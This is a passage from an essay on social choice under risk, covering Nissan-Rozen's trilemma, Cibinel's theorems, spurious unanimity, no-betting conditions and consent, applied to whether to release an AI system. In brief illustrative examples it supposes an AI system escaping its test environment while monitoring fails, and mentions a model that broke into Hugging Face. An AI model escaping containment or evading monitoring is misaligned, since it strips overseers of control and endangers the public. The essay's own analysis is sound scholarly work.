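Patient 1 is risk neutral and values A at 3.5 and B at 3.4. Patient 2 squares probabilities and values A at 2.7 and B at 2.65. Both prefer A, but in each state B has the higher total and divides it equally. Nissan-Rozen's trilemma is that unanimity, the Common Principle and pluralism about risk cannot all hold. The Common Principle favours a distribution that is sure to have both a higher total and a more equal division. Pluralism about risk lets people give outcomes weights that differ from their probabilities. Nissan-Rozen can construct a case where unanimity conflicts with the Common Principle whenever one patient is risk neutral and the other gives two equally likely states even slightly different weights.

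If everyone had the same risk attitude, expected utility theory would no longer conflict with anonymity, because society could add up identical utility functions and treat everybody alike. But sharing a risk attitude doesn't always solve the problem for people who weight probabilities. Nissan-Rozen claims that the trilemma cannot arise if everyone uses the same cautious weighting function, but Mogensen's gambles for Afryea and Beom-seok appear to be a counterexample, since both people square their probabilities and prefer F to E. If we add 0.005 to the welfare of the worse-off person in every outcome of E, then E has a higher total and a more equal distribution than F on every ticket. Afryea's preference for F hardly changes, and Beom-seok still prefers F by 0.020 to 0.017.

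Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, find a related conflict that does not involve how to divide welfare between people. They ask how well off a person is, given her prospects and her attitude to risk, and propose three conditions.

1. If one person is at least as well off as another in every state, she is at least as well off before the outcome is known.
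2. A person with a given risk attitude is better off with the prospects she prefers.
3. When there is no risk, attitudes to risk make no difference to how well off people are.

Suppose Cara and Dan each face a coin toss for an income of 16 or 0. Cara is cautious and finds the toss exactly as good as a certain 4, while Dan is risk neutral and values it at 8. By the third condition, they are equally well off if both have 16, if both have 0 or if both have a certain 4. By the first condition, they are equally well off with the toss. Since Cara is as well off with the toss as with a certain 4, Dan must be too. But Dan prefers the toss to a certain 4, so the second condition fails.

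Cibinel's first theorem concerns welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's welfare. Suppose two ill patients each have a welfare of 0. One medicine will raise one of them to 10 and leave the other at 0, with each equally likely to be cured. A second medicine is certain to raise both to 5. If both patients like risk, they prefer the first medicine, so by unanimity it is better. Its two possible outcomes are equally good, so by dominance each must be better than 5 for both. If both patients are cautious, the same reasoning makes 5 for both better than 10 for one and 0 for the other. The ranking of these outcomes therefore depends on the patients' attitudes to risk even though the welfare levels are the same, which contradicts welfarism.

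Welfarism is therefore incompatible with dominance, unanimity and a weak form of impartiality that applies only when everyone has the same attitude to risk. The theorem assumes that more than one attitude to risk in welfare can be rational. It doesn't assume expected utility theory, or that society can rank every pair of options.

Cibinel's second theorem shows that, even without welfarism, dominance and unanimity conflict with two other conditions taken together. One is that, in choices without risk, it does not matter which person gets which level of welfare. The other is that two outcomes are equally good if each person has the same welfare in both. The argument for Y in the Ann and Ben example uses both conditions. Someone who wants to keep unanimity and dominance must therefore let risk attitudes affect whose welfare counts for more, or let the goodness of an outcome depend on something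 besides welfare, such as how it came about.

### Giving up unanimity

Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve reject the unanimity principle because it can conflict with equality in the final outcome. Suppose two people can each have 5 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 10.2 and the other nothing. If both are risk neutral, they prefer the toss, because its expected value is 5.1 for each. But whoever wins, the other gets nothing, and a planner who cares enough about equality would think that outcome worse than 5 each.

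Their argument also applies to Ann and Ben. The planner does not know how the coin will land, but she knows that she would choose Y if she did, whether it landed heads or tails. Ann and Ben's agreement also depends on their not knowing the result, since after heads Ann would want Y, and after tails Ben would.

Nissan-Rozen objects that this does not explain why unanimity loses its force when everyone has the same evidence. Nearly everything people receive in real life is also uncertain, so a principle that applied only to guaranteed outcomes would hardly ever apply. For example, inflation may reduce the value of people's money, their house may burn down, or their body may reject a transplanted kidney.

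That is a good objection to abandoning unanimity altogether, but a weaker one to abandoning it only when some people would end up better off than others, as with Ann and Ben. Fleurbaey's criterion still follows unanimous preferences when, in every possible outcome, everyone would be as well off as everyone else. This seems the least bad reply for a release, although the planner must still tell two well-informed people that they won't get the option they both wanted.

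### Giving up dominance

A decision-maker can keep unanimity by caring about equality in people's expected utilities instead of in their final welfare. Fleurbaey calls this ex-ante egalitarianism and names the economist Peter Diamond among its advocates. Averaging certain equivalents, one of the rules considered earlier, also keeps unanimity and violates dominance. This rule assigns X a value of 5.5 and Y a value of 4.3, although total welfare is sure to be 2 higher under Y.

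In their puzzle about individual well-being, Fleurbaey and Zuber show that anyone who drops dominance and keeps the other two conditions must compare people by their certain equivalents, the sure incomes they value as much as their gambles. Suppose a fair coin toss decides two people's incomes. A cautious person with square-root utility gets 110 on heads and 11 on tails, while a risk-neutral person gets 100 on heads and 10 on tails. Their certain equivalents are 47.6 and 55, so the cautious person counts as worse off before the toss, even though she will be better off whichever way the coin lands.

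A planner who violates dominance also has trouble sticking to her decision. Suppose she has chosen X, and the coin has landed under a cup. If she lifts the cup, she will want to switch to Y whether she sees heads or tails. To carry out her plan, she must refuse to look. A regulator in this position would approve a release before a safety test, knowing that it would prefer the alternative whatever the result.

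She could reply that how she reached the outcome also matters, because Ann and Ben both got the prospects they wanted. But then she is saying that the outcomes under X contain something of value that the welfare numbers leave out, so she has not really given up dominance.

### Letting risk attitudes change the value of outcomes

Ann's caution might show that the numbers are incomplete. Nissan-Rozen considers a man who would rather live 27 more years for certain than have an even chance of 19 or 49. If not knowing when he will die makes him anxious, the outcomes should include the years he would spend worrying. Giving extra weight to the worse outcome as well would count his anxiety twice.

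Suppose feelings of this kind fully explain Ann's and Ben's preferences, and both are otherwise risk neutral. Gambling must then lower Ann's welfare by more than 1 unit, since she prefers 4 to a gamble that averages 5. The thrill of gambling must raise Ben's welfare by more than 1 unit, since he prefers the gamble to 6. Before we counted these feelings, Y had 2 more units of total welfare than X in each state. Once we include Ann's loss under Y and Ben's gain under X, X has the higher total on both heads and tails, so their preference for X no longer conflicts with total welfare.

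This answer fails if some of Ann's caution does not come from how gambling feels. Cibinel argues against the reply that any attitude to risk must be part of a person's welfare. If you cared only about how well off a patient was, you should surely rather learn that she dislikes risk and is in less pain than that she likes risk and is in more. Her attitude to risk should make no difference to what you hope for.

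The alternative is to keep the measure of welfare unchanged and let risk attitudes determine how much each person's welfare counts. Cibinel calls this the Risk-Priority View. Society adds up utility functions that reflect people's attitudes to risk in welfare, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, without claiming that these functions measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato can therefore say that, under risk, society may respect unanimous preferences both before and after the uncertainty resolves. If we scale Ann's and Ben's utilities from 0 at a welfare of 0 to 1 at a welfare of 10, X scores 1.63 on heads and 0.63 on tails, while Y scores 1.36 and 0.36. X now scores higher in both states, so there is no conflict.

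This view gives up impartiality. If the coin lands tails, society prefers 4 for Ann and nothing for Ben to 6 for Ben and nothing for Ann. Cibinel gives an example without any risk, in which a planner must give a benefit to either a risk-neutral person or a cautious one. On one version of the view, the risk-neutral person has priority if the benefit is 10 units, the cautious person has priority if it is 2, and neither has priority if it is 5. A hospital that followed this rule would have to ask patients about their attitudes to risk before deciding whom to treat, even if every treatment was certain to work.

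### Weighing complaints

Cibinel (2022) proposes deciding by the complaints each person could make about a choice, given their attitude to risk. In a simple version, if the planner chose Y, Ann and Ben could both complain that she could have given them prospects they preferred. Neither could make this complaint if she chose X. If unanswered complaints make an outcome worse, Y need not turn out better, even though its welfare levels are higher.

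The reply keeps both unanimity and dominance in this case only if each of the two complaints counts for more than 1 unit of welfare, because Y has 2 more units in each state. Suppose that under Y Ann could win 15 instead of 10 and Ben would get a certain 7. With the square-root and squared utilities, both would still narrowly prefer X, but total welfare under Y would be 8 higher on heads and 3 higher on tails, so complaints worth slightly more than 1 unit each would no longer be enough. A planner who always wanted to follow unanimous preferences would have to let complaints outweigh a welfare loss of any size.

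Cibinel describes a theory that goes to this extreme, the Unanimity Rule. It ranks one option at least as high as another only if everyone does, and it ranks outcomes in the same order as the options that produced them. In the four-party example with a 0.5% risk, the rule implies that a living standard of 10 after a catastrophe is better than the 100 everyone would have had without the release, because everyone preferred to take the risk. Cibinel rejects the rule because it gives no weight to how well off people are.

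Cibinel's own proposal is more moderate, but he places it in the same family because it lets two outcomes differ in value even if each person is equally well off in both. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that, given a common continuity assumption, any such theory must sometimes fail to prefer an outcome in which everyone is better off. Cibinel accepts that his proposal needs additions to be a complete theory of social choice.

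The timing of complaints also matters. Before the toss, both Ann and Ben would complain about Y and neither would complain about X. After the toss, one of them will have a complaint whichever option the planner chose. If the planner chose X, the loser (Ann on heads, Ben on tails) gets 6 less than under Y. If the planner chose Y, the other person gets 4 less than under X. A planner who minimises the largest complaint after the toss will therefore choose Y.

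*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* defends a third view, on which only objective risk, not mere ignorance, should reduce the weight of a complaint. If so, it matters whether the coin is still in the air or has already landed under the cup. Many dangers in a release are like the coin under the cup, because the model either has a serious flaw or does not, and its developer doesn't know which. A complaint about such a flaw would then keep its full weight, however unlikely the flaw had seemed.

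### When every outcome is shared equally

None of these replies is necessary if each outcome of both options leaves everyone equally well off. One outcome is then better than another only if everyone has more welfare in it. So if Y is better than X in every state, it gives everyone more welfare in every state, and no rational person could prefer X, whatever their attitude to risk or the probabilities they assign to the states.

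If Ann and Ben agreed to divide the total equally, X would give each of them 7 on heads and 2 on tails, and Y would give each of them 8 on heads and 3 on tails. Both would then choose Y, without having changed their attitudes to risk. Equality in only one option would not be enough. In Nissan-Rozen's example, B divides welfare equally in both states, but A does not, and the conflict remains.

In the four-party example, the parties have the same living standards as each other in every outcome. If their welfare is therefore equal too, a successful release is better than no release, and a failed one is worse. Neither option is better in every state, so the parties' agreement to a release at 0.5% cannot conflict with statewise dominance.

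### A shared catastrophe with unequal gains

The conflict can return if the parties share the catastrophe equally but not the gains. Suppose X is the release of a new AI system and Y is continued use of an older one, and the coin toss stands for the way the economy develops. The new system also has a separate probability q of causing a catastrophe that leaves both Ann and Ben at 0. With the square-root and squared utilities, Ann prefers the release as long as

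(1 − q) · √4 ≥ 0.5 · √10,

which means up to a 20.9% chance of catastrophe. Ben prefers it as long as

(1 − q) · 0.5 · 10² ≥ 6²,

which means up to 28%.

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, both therefore want the release, yet the old system would give a better set of welfare levels in every state. If there is no catastrophe, the comparison is the same as before. If there is one, the release leaves both at 0, while the old system would have given them 10 and 6 on heads or 6 and 0 on tails. If Ben were risk neutral and the old system gave him 4.5, the two would still agree to the release at any risk up to 10%. Everyone affected can thus prefer an option with a substantial chance of a shared catastrophe, even when an alternative without that danger is sure to turn out better.

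Unequal gains do not always have this effect. If there is one investor and one member of the public, and the investor is better off in every outcome of both options, the higher level of welfare always belongs to the investor. A better set of levels is then at least as good for both people, so they cannot both prefer the worse option. The conflict with anonymity arises only if who is better off varies between outcomes or options. A planner who adds up welfare can face a conflict even if the same person is always better off. If Ben had 100 more units in every outcome and used weighted probabilities, he would still prefer X, and total welfare under Y would still be 2 higher.

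For a planner who cares about equality, the conflict can arise between a release and no release, even if everyone is risk neutral. Suppose an AI system will make one of two equally large occupations prosperous and the other nearly worthless, and nobody knows which. Everyone's welfare, measured by living standards, is 100 without the system. A successful release gives one group 200 and the other 30, so each person's expected welfare given success is 115. A catastrophe leaves everyone with 10. All the workers therefore prefer the release if the risk of catastrophe is below about 14.3%.

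Now suppose society ranks outcomes by adding the square roots of people's welfare, which gives priority to the worse off. Counting one worker from each occupation, no release scores 20, a successful release scores 19.6 whichever occupation prospers, and a catastrophe scores 6.3. At a 3% risk of catastrophe, everyone would vote for release, even though society would rank every possible result of it below no release.

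A binding agreement to share the gains would remove this conflict. If the prosperous group had to compensate the other group after a success, everyone would have 115, which is better than 100 by society's standard too. The workers would still accept a risk of up to 14.3%, since their average after a success would not change. Unlike compensation for a catastrophe, these payments would be due when there was money to make them.

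## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Ann and Ben agreed that the coin was fair, but the parties to an AI release may all support it while disagreeing about what the system will do. Growiec and Prettner find three camps among people who make predictions about advanced AI: those who expect abundance, those who expect extinction, and those, often economists, who think both predictions are hugely exaggerated. An investor who expects abundance and a citizen who thinks the system will change very little could both vote to release it, although at least one of them must be wrong.

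### Opposite reasons for the same choice

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that such agreement should carry no weight. He imagines that an international organisation is willing to pay for a bridge between a poor country and a richer neighbour. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and ideas, which they hope will replace a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge only to make things a little more convenient, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this "spurious unanimity" as a reason to build it.

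He argues that whoever decides for society needs a reason to prefer one option to another. People's preference for an option is not enough, because they may be expressing a taste or overlooking a consequence. The unanimity principle also does not let the decision-maker bring in her own values, so her reasons have to come from the people's reasons. If those contradict each other, she cannot adopt them all and would need a further principle to choose between them. The agreement therefore gives her no reason to build the bridge or to refuse.

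A release can produce the same kind of agreement. Suppose two risk-neutral groups, A and B, measure in money their gains and losses compared with no release.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's gain | 10 | −12 | −50 |
| Group B's gain | −12 | 10 | −50 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −100 |
| Probability according to A | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Probability according to B | 5% | 90% | 5% |

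Group A expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 − 0.05 × 50 = 5.9. Group B expects to gain the same amount, so both accept the release. But the total is negative in every column, so if the groups shared any single belief, their expected gains would add up to less than zero and at least one group would expect to lose. They agree only because each expects to gain while the other loses.

Their disagreement also makes them tolerate more danger. If each group kept its odds of 18 to 1 on its favoured scenario, both would accept up to a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both thought the two scenarios equally likely, they would refuse the release even if a catastrophe were impossible. They would also refuse if they had to share all gains and losses equally, since each would then lose 1 in either scenario.

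Mongin shows that such cases are common in expected utility theory with personal probabilities, at least in the statistician Leonard Savage's standard version. If two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they agree on infinitely many choices for opposite reasons.

Harsanyi's theorem does not help here, because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin's earlier theorem shows that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, a society that satisfies Savage's axioms can follow their strict unanimous preferences only by copying one person's probabilities or utilities. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, it generally cannot satisfy the axioms. In the example, both groups want the release, but a society that added up their gains would reject it whatever probabilities it used.

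Mongin applies his argument even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second, while "sentimentalists" want the second and regret the first. If each group cares more about the effect it likes, both support the bridge, and Mongin still denies that their agreement settles anything. This seems to go too far, because both groups know what they will get and accept the effect they dislike, much as a buyer and a seller knowingly agree to a sale when they value a house differently.

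### A belief that everyone could share

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong. They find trade based on incompatible beliefs less convincing, since at least one of the traders may be mistaken.

Let dᵢ(s) be party i's gain in utility from the release if state s occurs, and pᵢ(s) the probability that party i gives to that state. Everyone prefers release if

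Σₛ pᵢ(s) dᵢ(s) > 0 for every party i.

The no-betting condition also requires a single set of probabilities p for which

Σₛ p(s) dᵢ(s) ≥ 0 for every party i.

The belief p only has to make the release worthwhile for everyone at once, even if nobody holds it. No such belief exists for groups A and B, so their agreement does not count.

Gilboa and his co-authors also proved that a suitable p exists unless some weighting of the parties' gains gives a negative total in every state, which makes the condition easier to check. In the example, equal weights give totals of −2, −2 and −100, so the release fails the condition. A regulator could run this check without asking anyone for a probability.

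### Beliefs in between

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion For Models With Distorted Beliefs*, use the parties' actual beliefs instead. In slides on the paper, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe is 90% sure that it is natural and Bob is 90% sure that it is artificial. They bet $100, but they must cut the pillow open to find out, and they share the $50 cost of a new one. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 − 25 = $55, but together they are certain to lose $50.

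A planner who does not know which of them is right can consider every mixture of their beliefs,

p = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + … + λₙpₙ,

where the weights λ are not negative and add up to 1. An option is inefficient under p if some available alternative would give every party a higher expected utility. It is belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every such mixture, and belief-neutral efficient if it is efficient under every mixture.

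Under A's belief, A gains 5.9 from the release and B loses 12.8, so cancelling it without compensation would leave A worse off. But if B paid A 9 to cancel it, both would be better off under that belief than with the release. Under every mixture of the two beliefs, the chance of catastrophe is 5% and the expected total is −6.9, so a suitable payment always exists. The release is therefore belief-neutral inefficient if the groups can pay each other, but not if they can't.

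Many options will be efficient under some mixtures of beliefs and inefficient under others. Brunnermeier and his co-authors accept that their ranking is incomplete and aim mainly to identify speculation that makes people collectively poorer or richer.

### Agreed and disputed probabilities

Groups A and B disagree about who will profit but agree on a 5% chance of catastrophe. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, treat these two kinds of uncertainty separately. They describe each state as a pair (s, o). Everyone gives o the same probability, q(o), so they call this uncertainty objective. Person i gives s a probability pᵢ(s) of their own, so that uncertainty is subjective. In the example, o determines whether there is a catastrophe, and s determines which group would profit if there is none. Person i's expected utility is

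Uᵢ = Σₛ Σₒ q(o) pᵢ(s) uᵢ(s, o).

Mongin and Pivato offer two ways to reach a social decision. One keeps the unanimity principle in full and adds up everyone's Uᵢ, each calculated with that person's own beliefs. The sum for the two groups is 11.8, so society approves the release. But once scenario 1 has occurred, society has to weight each group's utility by the probability the group had given that scenario. Group A then counts 18 times as much as group B, and society rates the result as good although the unweighted total is −2. Mongin and Pivato mention the defence that people who predicted correctly deserve a reward, and the reply that those who predicted badly may need compensation. After a release, the weights would mean that people's losses counted for less because they had not expected them.

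The other way follows unanimous preferences only about objective uncertainty, with s held fixed. Society forms its own probabilities π(s) for the disputed part, and maximises

W = Σₛ Σₒ π(s) q(o) Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ(s, o),

where rᵢ is the weight of person i. With equal weights the release scores −6.9 whatever π is, so society rejects it. This does not override any agreement about objective uncertainty. If both groups knew that A would be the one to profit, A would expect to gain 7 and B to lose 13.9, and B would object.

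This second method suits a release better, but it has two limits. "Objective" here means only that everyone agrees, so a 5% estimate would count as objective even if everyone were wrong. If the parties disagree about the chance of catastrophe, that chance becomes part of the subjective uncertainty. Society then needs its own estimate, and the theory does not specify where that should come from.

### When success would benefit everyone

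The no-betting condition rules out the two groups' release only because no scenario benefits both. Suppose we add a third scenario in which each group gains 1, and both give it a one-in-a-million chance. The release would be worthwhile for both if they shared the belief that this scenario is certain, so it now meets the condition, although it is practically as bad as before.

A dangerous release usually includes a state in which everyone gains, namely success. In the four-party example, success doubles everyone's living standard, so anyone who believed a catastrophe was impossible would want the release, whatever their attitude to risk. That belief is enough to satisfy the no-betting condition, so the condition adds nothing to ordinary unanimity here. It rules out bets in which one party's gain is another's loss, but not agreement based on mistakes about a danger that threatens all of them.

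Suppose the investors and developers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the users at 2% and the public at 0.5%. Each estimate is below that party's own threshold, so all four accept the release. Mongin considered limiting the unanimity principle to cases where people agree on how to rank the outcomes and how to rank their probabilities. This agreement would pass that test, because everyone thinks success is better and more likely than catastrophe.

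Mongin and Pivato discuss two stricter conditions. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that society follow unanimous preferences only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to the events that determine the outcomes. Alon and Gayer require that, according to each party's beliefs, every party would gain. The table shows what each condition requires when the choice is whether to release the system and success would benefit everyone.

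| Condition | What it requires | Result for these estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unanimity | Each party's estimate is below its own threshold | Supports release |
| No-betting | The same | Supports release |
| Belief-neutral efficiency | The highest estimate is below the highest threshold | Release is efficient |
| Alon and Gayer | The highest estimate is below the lowest threshold | No support |
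| Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler | All estimates are the same and below the lowest threshold | No support |

Belief-neutral efficiency is easy to achieve because one willing party is enough. At a 10% risk, the investors still want the release, so withholding the system would not make everyone better off, even though the release would leave users and the public much worse off in expectation.

Alon and Gayer's condition fits the problem best. Under it, the public's agreement supports the release only if the public would still gain under the investors' higher estimate of the danger. The condition is hard to meet because one pessimistic party can keep it from being met. It also offers no protection if every party underestimates the danger. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) addresses that problem by examining which belief a planner should use if she fears that everyone's beliefs are distorted.

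As stated in the table, all five conditions require each party to have an exact estimate of the risk, but many people have none for something as unfamiliar as an AI catastrophe. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition may be too narrow for people who do not think in terms of single probabilities.

### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

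For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

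The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five risks the experts rated most severe. The last column gives this probability if governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Current practices continue | 95% confidence interval | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
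| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual answers, so they don't show that the experts nearly agree. About 120 experts claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If all of them answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since nobody could answer less than zero, some must have given very high figures. Saeri and colleagues write that the experts "diverge sharply" on catastrophic outcomes. The experts disagreed more about dangers without a track record, such as dangerous capabilities and AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

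Other groups give different figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records did. Saeri and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That is not very reassuring for a release decision, because a factor of ten separates a risk of 0.5%, which all four parties would accept, from one of 5%, which the public would refuse.

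The study gives good reason to expect that the parties to a release would hold very different beliefs, since even specialists who have thought about these dangers for years disagree widely. But its figures cannot serve as estimates for a particular release, because they cover AI as a whole and a loss of $100 billion is far milder than the catastrophe in the four-party example. The panel may also have been unusually worried, since some experts volunteered and each rated only risks in their own field.

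### Sharing evidence before the vote

If people disagree because they know different things, the obvious remedy is to share what they know before they vote. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, somebody draws a card from a deck with one joker. Alice learns privately that the card is not from a black suit, and Bob that it is not from a red one. Each thinks there is only about a 4% chance that it is the joker, and would rather bet on an ordinary card. If they shared what they had learned, they would know that the card is the joker. Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance.

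The same thing could happen before a release. Suppose a system will cause a catastrophe if and only if it can escape its test environment and its monitoring fails. At first everyone gives each of these a 5% chance, independent of the other, so the risk is 0.25%. The developers then discover that the system can escape, and the users discover that the monitoring fails, but neither group tells the other. Both now put the risk at 5%, which is below the developers' threshold of 23.1% and the users' 5.3%, so both accept a release that is certain to cause a catastrophe. The problem would not show up under any of the conditions in the table, because the two groups have the same preference and the same estimate. Averaging their estimates would not help, since the average is also 5%.

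The groups would not even have to exchange their test results. If the developers announced their estimate of 5%, the users could work out that the developers had found a way for the system to escape, since otherwise the estimate would have been zero. Mongin makes this point with an example in which two people draw balls from an urn and reverse their judgements once they hear each other's. He connects it with Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that if two people start with the same probabilities, their revised probabilities must be equal once these are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the revised probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

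The theorem depends on people starting from the same probabilities. Where there is little evidence, they may start from different ones and have no agreed way to settle the difference. The survey by Saeri and colleagues partly tested this. The experts saw each other's ratings and written reasons and could revise their own answers, but they still disagreed. However, the survey form came pre-filled with each expert's earlier answers, which may have discouraged changes, and reading short anonymous comments is not the same as studying a developer's test records.

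Making everyone's preferences public would not be enough either. Mongin and Pivato report a result by Nehring and by Chambers and Hayashi, who apply the unanimity principle only when it is common knowledge that an option is better for everyone. Even then, a society that also respects statewise dominance can follow the principle in general only if everyone started with the same probabilities for the events that are common knowledge.

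Sharing evidence is still worthwhile because it is the only remedy here for complementary ignorance. If sharing evidence brought groups A and B to a common belief, at least one of them would withdraw its support. If their beliefs still differed, their agreement would remain spurious, however well informed they were.

### Is it paternalistic to discount such agreement?

If everyone affected wants a release, it may seem arrogant for a planner to say their agreement does not count. Economists who propose these conditions take this worry seriously. In another set of slides, Brunnermeier and colleagues criticise the common assumption that the planner knows the true probabilities, and write that "One cannot liberally overturn revealed beliefs."

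For groups A and B the charge is weak. A planner who rejects their release does so because they cannot both be right, and together they will lose whichever group is right. She does not claim to know better than they do which scenario will occur. The charge has more force in the four-party example, where Alon and Gayer's condition would set aside the public's agreement because the investors think the risk is higher than the public does. Even then, the planner is not imposing her own opinion. The public might well change its mind if it knew the investors' estimate, so it is doubtful that its agreement was informed consent.

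For Mongin, spurious unanimity leaves the question open, so finding that agreement is spurious removes one argument for a release without supplying an argument for a ban. In an interview with the Global Network for Advanced Management (2015), Gilboa likewise said that the no-betting paper gives reasons to rethink the standard analysis, not practical advice on regulating markets. Joe and Bob paid for their own pillow, and there was little reason to stop them. But nobody can opt out of a shared catastrophe, so society has to decide collectively whether to allow a release and needs a good reason for either choice.

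Using these tests as rules for regulators raises another difficulty, shown by a paradox of Crès and Tvede that Mongin and Pivato cite. In the paradox, a regulator that approves several related non-speculative transactions must also approve speculative ones to be consistent. A regulator that assessed each stage of a release separately might face a similar problem.

Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, whose view Mongin and Pivato also discuss, defend following people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves, for reasons similar to Nissan-Rozen's. They argue that no outcome is ever final, so it is arbitrary for a planner to trust people's preferences only about final outcomes. Their argument is reasonable when applied to success, because a living standard of 200 might last a century or collapse within a decade. It is much less persuasive when applied to extinction, which leaves no later outcomes for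 people to disagree about.

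## Who must consent and what consent can justify

Suppose the parties have shared their evidence, hold the same beliefs and all want the release. Their agreement is no longer spurious, but it justifies exposing everyone to a risk of catastrophe only if it works like ordinary consent. Consent changes what other people may do to someone. For example, a surgeon may operate on a willing patient, but operating without her permission is assault, even if the operation helps her. Adding up harms and benefits misses this difference. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that utilitarianism makes no moral distinction between facing a serious danger for one's own gain and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose.

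### The conditions of valid consent

Under the rules of medical research, a volunteer's consent to a drug trial normally counts only if she understands the risks, nobody has pressured her, she can refuse without penalty, and she can leave the trial later.

A developer can go some way towards informing people by publishing its test results and its estimate of the risk. But Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that for a layperson the chance that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger, and that it is not irrational to doubt them. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. A citizen thinks there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the true figure is 20%. Her own estimate is then

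0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%,

which is above the public's threshold of 0.75%. More than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. To inform her properly, the developer would also have to publish its record of past errors, such as OpenAI's underestimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face.

Some of the information that informed consent requires doesn't exist before a release. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of car airbags. Before their mass introduction around 1990, engineers tested them on dummies of many body weights, including infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, most of them slightly, and engineers could fix the problem only by studying real accidents. A staged release lets a developer learn in the same way, but its first users accept a risk that nobody yet understands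 well.

It is also hard to keep the decision free from pressure. Suppose refusing the system would make a country fall behind its rivals and leave everyone with a living standard of 50 instead of 100. If we ignore any danger from the rivals' own systems, the public's threshold rises from 0.75% to 3.8%, so it now accepts a release with a 3% risk. Whether this acceptance is free depends partly on who made the alternative so bad. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because she is ill consents freely, but not if the surgeon poisoned her first. A developer resembles that surgeon if it helped to start the race and then cites the race as the reason to accept its product.

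Individuals cannot opt out of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. A patient can avoid the risks of an operation by declining it, whatever other patients decide, but a person who declines to use an AI system loses its benefits and is still exposed to the catastrophe. Refusing would protect her only if it stopped the release for everyone, so she would need a veto. Users who accept a product's terms can therefore consent to bad advice or a loss of privacy for themselves, but they cannot consent to a catastrophe on behalf of people who never saw the terms.

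Withdrawing consent has an effect only while somebody can still act on it, so it achieves nothing after an irreversible disaster. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone may have kept a copy that the developer cannot switch off.

A developer could meet all these conditions by offering a model to willing, well-informed users, keeping the ability to switch it off, and making sure that failures harmed nobody else. But a release that could cause a shared catastrophe always fails the condition that people can refuse the risk, even if the developer meets the others.

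### Children and future people

More than two billion of the people exposed to a shared catastrophe are children. Parents routinely consent to medical treatment for their children, but they are supposed to act in the child's interests, which can conflict with their own when the decision is whether to release an AI system. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the risk of catastrophe from 3% to 1%. A healthy five-year-old loses little by waiting, while her grandfather may not live to see the benefits. If he votes on her behalf as he would for himself, he will accept a risk that she has good reason to avoid.

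A representative also has to choose an attitude to risk for somebody who hasn't formed one. A mother with the users' threshold of 5.3% has no particular reason to think her daughter will grow up to share it. Buchak's default, the most cautious reasonable attitude, suits this case better than a poll of adults.

Future people cannot appoint a representative or dismiss a bad one. Extinction would also prevent them from existing, and Mogensen doubts that a person who never exists has any level of welfare to protect. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* offers a related reason to give future people less weight. It distinguishes definite standpoints, which we know belong to actual people, from indefinite ones, which may belong to nobody. It argues that definite standpoints take priority because only actual people can supply reasons. On this view, the standpoint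 of a child alive today takes priority over that of somebody who will be born in 2150 only if humanity survives.

That argument concerns what we owe to particular individuals, so it leaves open how bad it would be to lose all later generations. A government could appoint a guardian to argue for the interests of those generations, and this might lead to better decisions. But the guardian would be giving an opinion about what is good for them, and calling that their consent would be misleading.

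### What people would agree to

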